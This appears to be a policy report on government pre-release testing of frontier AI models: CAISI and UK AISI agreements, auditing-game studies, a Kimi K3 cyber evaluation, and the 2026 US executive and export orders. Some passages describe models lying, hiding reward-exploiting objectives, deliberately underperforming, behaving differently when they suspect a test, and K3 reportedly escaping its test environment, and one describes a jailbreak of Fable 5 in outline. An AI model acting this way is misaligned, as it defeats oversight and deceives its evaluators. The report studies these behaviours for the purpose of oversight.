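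Most worryingly, the probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, such as a model claiming not to know the answer to a dangerous question when it did. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, in which models picked a wrong answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Extra training data made probes that saw hidden layers slightly worse at catching unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they fitted the lies in that data too closely. A regulator can't expect to have labelled examples of the lies it most wants to catch, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to practice than 0.99.

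More data or compute can replace access when the question is about the overall pattern of a model's outputs, but not when the outputs lack the information the auditor needs, as with the swapped answers. In lie detection, more data or compute can partly replace access, and how much this takes depends on the model.

This evidence comes from simple cases. The classifiers had five inputs and three small hidden layers, and learned from artificial data. Even the four language models are far behind the frontier of late 2026. The simulated auditors could not base their next question on the last answer, read the developer's records or interview its staff. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound, since a better method might get more from the same resources. They did not test access to weights or training data. In their study, "compute" means the size of the probe, whereas a government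 tester uses most of its compute to run the frontier model through long tasks, so their finding that compute adds little to lie detection is not a reason to give testers less of it.

### Auditing games

A test with human auditors gives some support for deeper access. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which researchers hide a flaw in a model and teams try to find it. The model's secret objective was to get high scores from its training process by exploiting errors in the scoring, and its makers had trained it not to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to ordinary access through a programming interface failed.

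One team's failure is weak evidence, and the comparison can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran another game that year, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used as the investigator an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent questioned each model, sometimes with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

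The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. White-box tools were less useful. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

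The agent often used its tools badly, sometimes ignoring them and sometimes following false leads. One white-box tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, caused some models to report faults they did not have. A more capable investigator might do better, but a government that got white-box access without skilled staff could easily learn less than a good team with well-designed prompts.

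The successful team in 2025 had the training data, which none of the tools in AuditBench gave the agent, and this difference helps reconcile the two results. A government that asks for the weights would be wise to ask for the training records as well.

Even a skilled evaluator with full access may misjudge a model, because models often identify a situation as a possible test and behave differently when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when researchers deleted references to a possible test from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

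## US testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government tests frontier models before release mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI has no power to demand models, so it signs agreements with developers, who provide them voluntarily, often in versions that ordinary customers cannot buy.

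### The agreements

In August 2024 the office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute would also work with each company on ways to measure and reduce risks, and with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

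These agreements outlasted the Biden reporting duty, which President Trump cancelled in January 2025. Testing also continued after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI that June, dropping the word "safety" from its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs". NIST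 did not say which terms had changed.

By May 11 the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website without giving a reason (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Reuters). In the autumn the office changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The agreements with these five developers all predate the new name.

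### What developers hand over

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. NIST says developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This access is probably the biggest practical difference between the agreements and a purchase.

CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments. Test questions about weapons may contain secrets that officials can't send to a company's ordinary servers. But NIST's current description of the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations of national security risks. A June 2026 executive order assigned classified cyber benchmarking to other agencies, including the National Security Agency.

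Specialists from other parts of government can join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. CAISI needs this help because few people can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen or nerve agent would work, and most of them don't work at a standards agency.

According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from May 2026, the taskforce had not disclosed which benchmarks (standardised tests) it would use. CAISI has also sought private tests from outside the government. In February 2025 it announced a cooperative research and development agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations. Such agreements let government and industry do research together, so this one gave CAISI a new test rather than early access to a frontier model.

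The first result, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 expert-written questions about work that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered questions even when they identified them as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

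After a test, CAISI gives the developer feedback. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides how to respond.

### What the announcements leave open

NIST's announcements describe the agreements only in outline. The 2024 announcement said the government would get access to "major new models" but didn't define "major". The 2026 announcement says the agreements "enable" the government to evaluate models before release, which doesn't guarantee access to every model. A developer might reasonably decide that an update was too minor to hand over, and outsiders couldn't check whether CAISI agreed.

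The announcements also give no minimum testing time. Charnock and colleagues proposed at least 20 business days even for a low-risk model, but under the terms NIST has described, a developer could deliver a model three days before launch. NIST also doesn't say whether the developer must wait for the results or can stop CAISI from publishing them, or how either side can end the agreement.

It is also unclear whether the agreements cover a model that the developer never intends to sell. NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had tested state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. But if a developer kept its best model for internal research, as some people at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, a promise tied to public release might never apply.

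### A test from start to finish

CAISI's published evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows in some detail how CAISI tests models. Moonshot did not submit K3 under one of CAISI's agreements. It released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested K3 together and published their results on July 23. An American developer could have given CAISI a copy of its model to start testing before release.

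UK AISI and CAISI focused their testing of Kimi K3 on cyberattacks. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They compared K3 with leading American models whose system-level safeguards were off. K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest at cyberattacks among models with downloadable weights. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest models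 reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because an attempt that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 3.

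The testers also placed K3 on a general scale of cyber ability, using a method based on item response theory. The theory, which is also used in school examinations, jointly estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. K3's position was less certain than the other models' because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

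UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the end. The week of testing produced a useful estimate of how well K3 could attack when asked, but revealed much less about what it might do unasked. According to Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, K3 escaped from its test environment during an outside evaluation in August and reached the open internet.

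### The testing record

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST did not say how many took place before a model's release, how long they lasted or how often they led a developer to change something.

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are public. NIST lists 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine public benchmarks, in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, and on one of its own, which tested whether a model could translate software tools between programming languages. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones.

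CAISI has practical reasons to publish more about Chinese models than American ones. It can test a model with downloadable weights without the developer's permission, and the AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. As a result, the public can check CAISI's methods but learns little about what it does with the special access American developers provide.

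In June 2026 the White House reportedly restricted publication further. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, says that officials, worried about the misuse of advanced models, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally.

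The pause was partial. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the office had stopped publishing its research, but three of the four evaluations of Chinese models on NIST's list came out after the reported order. Khanna's narrower complaint was that CAISI had reportedly stopped including findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models.

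The best public evidence that American models benefit from the testing comes from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the US and UK institutes access to their systems so that government researchers could find flaws for the companies to fix. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the American researchers' work with OpenAI uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in its agent, a product that carries out tasks for a user, which OpenAI's engineers had at first thought harmless. The government work with Anthropic revealed a weakness so serious that the company rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them.

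These accounts come from the companies, which could choose which successes to publicise. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent a mistake by its own engineers. Anthropic also concluded that deeper access could help government testers find more sophisticated flaws, which fits the evidence from the auditing games.

### What voluntary testing can achieve

One advantage of the voluntary system is speed, because CAISI can test a model without first winning a court case or writing a regulation. Its agreements can also change as the technology does. Developers seem to trust CAISI, since they give it models without safeguards. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, calls NIST's experts a trusted resource for American developers and argues that publishing their findings helps researchers and businesses (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*,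 2026).

OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is some evidence that cooperation works, although a company might also support the center because it can't punish companies.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that many people consider CAISI's staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none by CAISI. This makes CAISI's contribution hard to judge, because it may have reported its findings privately or concentrated on measuring the models' abilities.

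A weakness of these agreements is that a developer can decline. According to sources at leading companies in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), developers cooperate partly to avoid "more draconian steps". If so, access depends on a believable threat of regulation, and developers might give less access to a government that promised never to regulate.

CAISI also has no power of its own to block a release. Suppose it finds, two days before a launch, that a model can break into well-defended networks and that its safeguards are easy to defeat. CAISI can warn the developer and other agencies, but it cannot make the developer delay the launch.

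Other officials may have that power, but they don't have to follow CAISI's advice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days earlier, but that its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. Bills in Congress would at least make the office harder to sideline by writing its role into law.

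For now, CAISI's position depends heavily on the White House. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director, reportedly in part because the White House was hostile to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director then served as acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

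Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring CAISI more money and attention. The connection could also make developers more cautious. Anthropic, for example, has been asked to show its unreleased models to an administration it is fighting in court.

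## The US executive order of June 2026 and the export order against Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model already on sale. Developers may still decline the review, but they now have to consider how Commerce might respond.

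The order was largely a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April that could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general sale and gave it to about 50 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

### The terms of the executive order

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to design a testing system within 60 days. They had to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which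 models qualify, after consulting the head of CISA and White House advisers on cyber policy and science. Because the threshold is based on cyber abilities, a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. The government and the developer choose those partners together. An earlier draft of the order, which leaked in May and which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days.

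The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days. The period also ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to power companies on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1. Government testers could have it from September 1, which would barely allow the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum. If the developer plans to keep the model for its own use, there is no planned release to count back from.

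Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers can therefore ignore the framework without breaking the law. The order also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that takes part can't rely on it in court if the government keeps the model too long or mishandles it.

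The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the framework might miss important risks if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the reviews were too short. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order also relies on existing funds. The Treasury, for instance, had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse that the order requires it to set up to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

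### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected Glasswing partners for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for it to sell such a model to the public.

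Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans.

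Lutnick gave no details of the security concern in the letter, but it soon became clear that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. In the administration's account, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

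Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It argued that if every developer had to recall a product over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

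Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific and the government has published nothing to contradict it. The best argument for Commerce's position is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos-level hacking abilities. A small weakness in them might have been an early sign of a larger one. But the jailbreak does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and had gone to partners Anthropic chose.

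At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. That answer seems inconsistent with the reports that CAISI's findings had little influence. Kessler also acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to.

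On June 26 Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 in a second letter. He allowed Anthropic to provide the model without a licence to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it too. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic discussed the other partners with the government.

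### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

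The regulation is a poor fit for an order that covered every foreign national. For example, a Canadian paralegal using Fable 5 to summarise contracts has no obvious connection to Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds was unprecedented.

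It is also unclear whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets back a reply, without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. Commerce's case was stronger when applied to the few Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

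Commerce could argue that access to a model lets rivals copy much of its ability through distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good answer, but it is weaker if distillation proves much easier than reverse engineering.

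Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the courts less reason to rule on the question. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer while that question is still open.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce has said little in public about what it obtained. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without explaining further. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X when the controls ended that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

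Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It adds that government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

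Anthropic also promised designated government partners early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. Its technical staff will work with the government's testers. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test its fixes, and show them its reports on malicious users before publication. It will also take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse, set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. It will help develop a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

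These promises go further than the executive order in some respects. They are not limited to hacking, and they cover the safeguards as well as the model. But Anthropic did not promise a minimum number of days or say how much computing power it would provide, and it decides which models are a material advance.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic describes the commitments as partly work it was already doing and partly its own new proposals. The two accounts are compatible, since a company whose best product is off the market has a strong incentive to offer generous commitments.

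### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early customers

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but the government had seen a preview of the model's capabilities and asked for a limited release first. OpenAI complied and began with a few "trusted partners", whose names it had given to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the change with the words "Bad news". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both OpenAI and Altman, and cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

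OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, and said that such reviews were not sustainable. How far the government chose the customers is hard to tell from what OpenAI has published. Sharing a customer list with officials does not amount to asking for their approval, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a geopolitical analysis firm, describes the first customers as entities that the federal government had vetted.

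Three weeks later, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the summary in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the access lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, which would mean that it only makes requests that companies can refuse.

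The government had shown an interest in who gets access to frontier models before the executive order. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those organisations and the government. Because the government uses these models heavily, it can benefit directly when fewer customers share them, which is a reason for someone else to check its decisions.

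### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4 officials went through the finished version with a group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They told the public nothing about its contents, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they had no plans to publish it.

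The fullest public account is *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on other press reports and a source familiar with the briefing. The table compares that account with the text of the order.

| | Executive order | Framework, as Nolan reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national security risks |
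| Version | A model "under development" | A version as close to launch as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director designates models after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Protection | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk | High-security environments with detailed logs of access |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Apparently left out |

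If this is right, the framework may cover more kinds of risk than the order but fewer models. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which a cyber benchmark would miss, but models that anyone can download seem to be exempt. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", so a developer could read the framework and still not know whether it covered its next model.

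Testing a nearly finished model produces results that apply to the version people will use. But it leaves the developer little time to fix what the testers find, and does nothing about the months in which the company may already have used the model internally. Reportedly, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, which might partly address internal use. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a serious restriction on internal deployment, but the word could also refer to government employees.

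Many people outside the briefing have tried to see the text. The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a lawsuit on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, asking for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the scheme (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported that month in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right had also called for publication.

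The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but at the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of early December 2026, the White House appears not to have published or revised the framework. It is also not publicly known whether a developer that joins may show the same model to a foreign government, which Conner (2026) lists as an open question in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

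### Is it licensing in practice?

Critics across the political spectrum have called the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank generally friendly to the industry, argued in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really set up an involuntary approval regime, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The liberal Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could prove more burdensome than anything President Biden did.

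The text of the order supports the administration. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the president could not have lawfully imposed licensing through this order because he invoked no statute that would allow it. It expects that courts would quickly stop an attempt. That seems right about the order, but Commerce used a different law to stop Fable 5, and the model stayed off the market for two and a half weeks without a court ruling on whether that law applied.

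Kessler's testimony is the best evidence that the executive order and the export order are connected. Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. If BIS can carry out that threat, it does not need a formal licensing rule to make developers come forward.

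This is still not quite licensing. An ordinary licensing law bars anyone from selling the product without permission, whereas a developer may release a model without asking and hope that Commerce does nothing. The pressure also falls mainly on a few American companies with closed models. For them, the practical difference from licensing is small. OpenAI postponed a launch at officials' request and broadened the release after they agreed.

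In other ways a licence would be better for developers, because licensing laws usually publish their criteria, set time limits and allow appeals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action "the worst version" of licensing, since it came after the model's release, followed no agreed threshold and applied to a company the administration was already fighting. Officials may have acted out of alarm about hacking, which would fit the fairly quick reversal, but outsiders can't rule out retaliation when the government gives its reasons only in private.

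Several critics think the government should have the power to stop a dangerous release. On the day it received the order, Anthropic said the government should have this power if it came from a statute and the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. It worries that under the present system a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the list of trusted partners is secret, so outsiders could not easily tell.

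### The case for secrecy, and who bears the cost

According to TechRadar, the White House believes there are legitimate reasons to keep parts of the evaluation secret. The case for keeping the benchmark secret is strong. If the test questions were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and a foreign military could learn which abilities American experts consider most dangerous. Hiding the exact threshold might also be justified, since a developer could otherwise aim to score just below it.

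It is a much weaker reason to hide the rest of the framework. How long a review lasts, how the government protects a company's secrets and how it chooses trusted partners are procedural questions, and the answers would not help anyone attack a network. The order did not classify the framework, and a White House official did not claim that it was classified, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

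The administration also values flexibility. A private letter can take effect within minutes, and Lutnick relaxed the first one two weeks later without writing a new regulation. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Speed matters when a model's abilities can surprise even its developer. But Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that major policy now arrived in letters to single companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. The June letter showed Anthropic's competitors that Commerce was willing to act, but not which kind of jailbreak would make it act again.

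Smaller developers complain instead that they have to guess what the final text says, while the largest companies commented on the draft, have seen the final version and can plan their releases around it. Developers of open-weight models were largely left out of the briefings, and Nolan reports that even companies that work with such models don't know whether they could submit one. Some fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

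Exemption has benefits too, because a company trying to catch up with the leaders avoids the cost and delay of a review. But leaving out open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds. Open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among those that most worry Washington. Those companies would be very unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review, but the government can test their models without asking once they publish the weights. American open-weight developers are the ones whose cooperation before release would help, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

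Another objection concerns the NSA, which helps write the benchmark and set the threshold, and whose director then decides which models exceed that threshold. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA is a sensible choice on technical grounds, because few organisations know as much about cyberattacks. But it also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so it could have its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws, and might prefer that few others had one.

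The duty to consult CISA and the White House is some check on the NSA's director, but they all belong to the same administration. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that the country should not accept consequential AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The government could apply that principle here by letting cleared experts from outside the NSA repeat a sample of its tests. They could check, without making the test questions public, whether the NSA applied the same threshold to every company.

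## The UK AI Security Institute and access without legal powers

Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power over developers, and the companies whose models it most wants to test are mostly American. Those companies have often given it unreleased models anyway, sometimes with the safeguards off. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, and AISI had no legal power to demand earlier access.

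### How AISI obtains models

The British government set up AISI in 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety. The institute researches and tests models but does not regulate anyone. Its access depends on cooperation with individual developers, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". These include joint work with CAISI to find flaws in the companies' safeguards, for which both developers gave AISI non-public tools and details of how the safeguards work. The government learns about the risks, and the developers get free help from experts in finding such flaws.

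Developers can stop giving AISI access whenever they like. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy on AI safety. The second is a "lack of statutory powers for model access", and others include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop. If a developer declined to hand over a model, AISI could not compel it to. Like CAISI, AISI also can't delay a release.

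### Proposals for a legal right

In mid-October 2026 the government proposed a legal power of this kind, in a new clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

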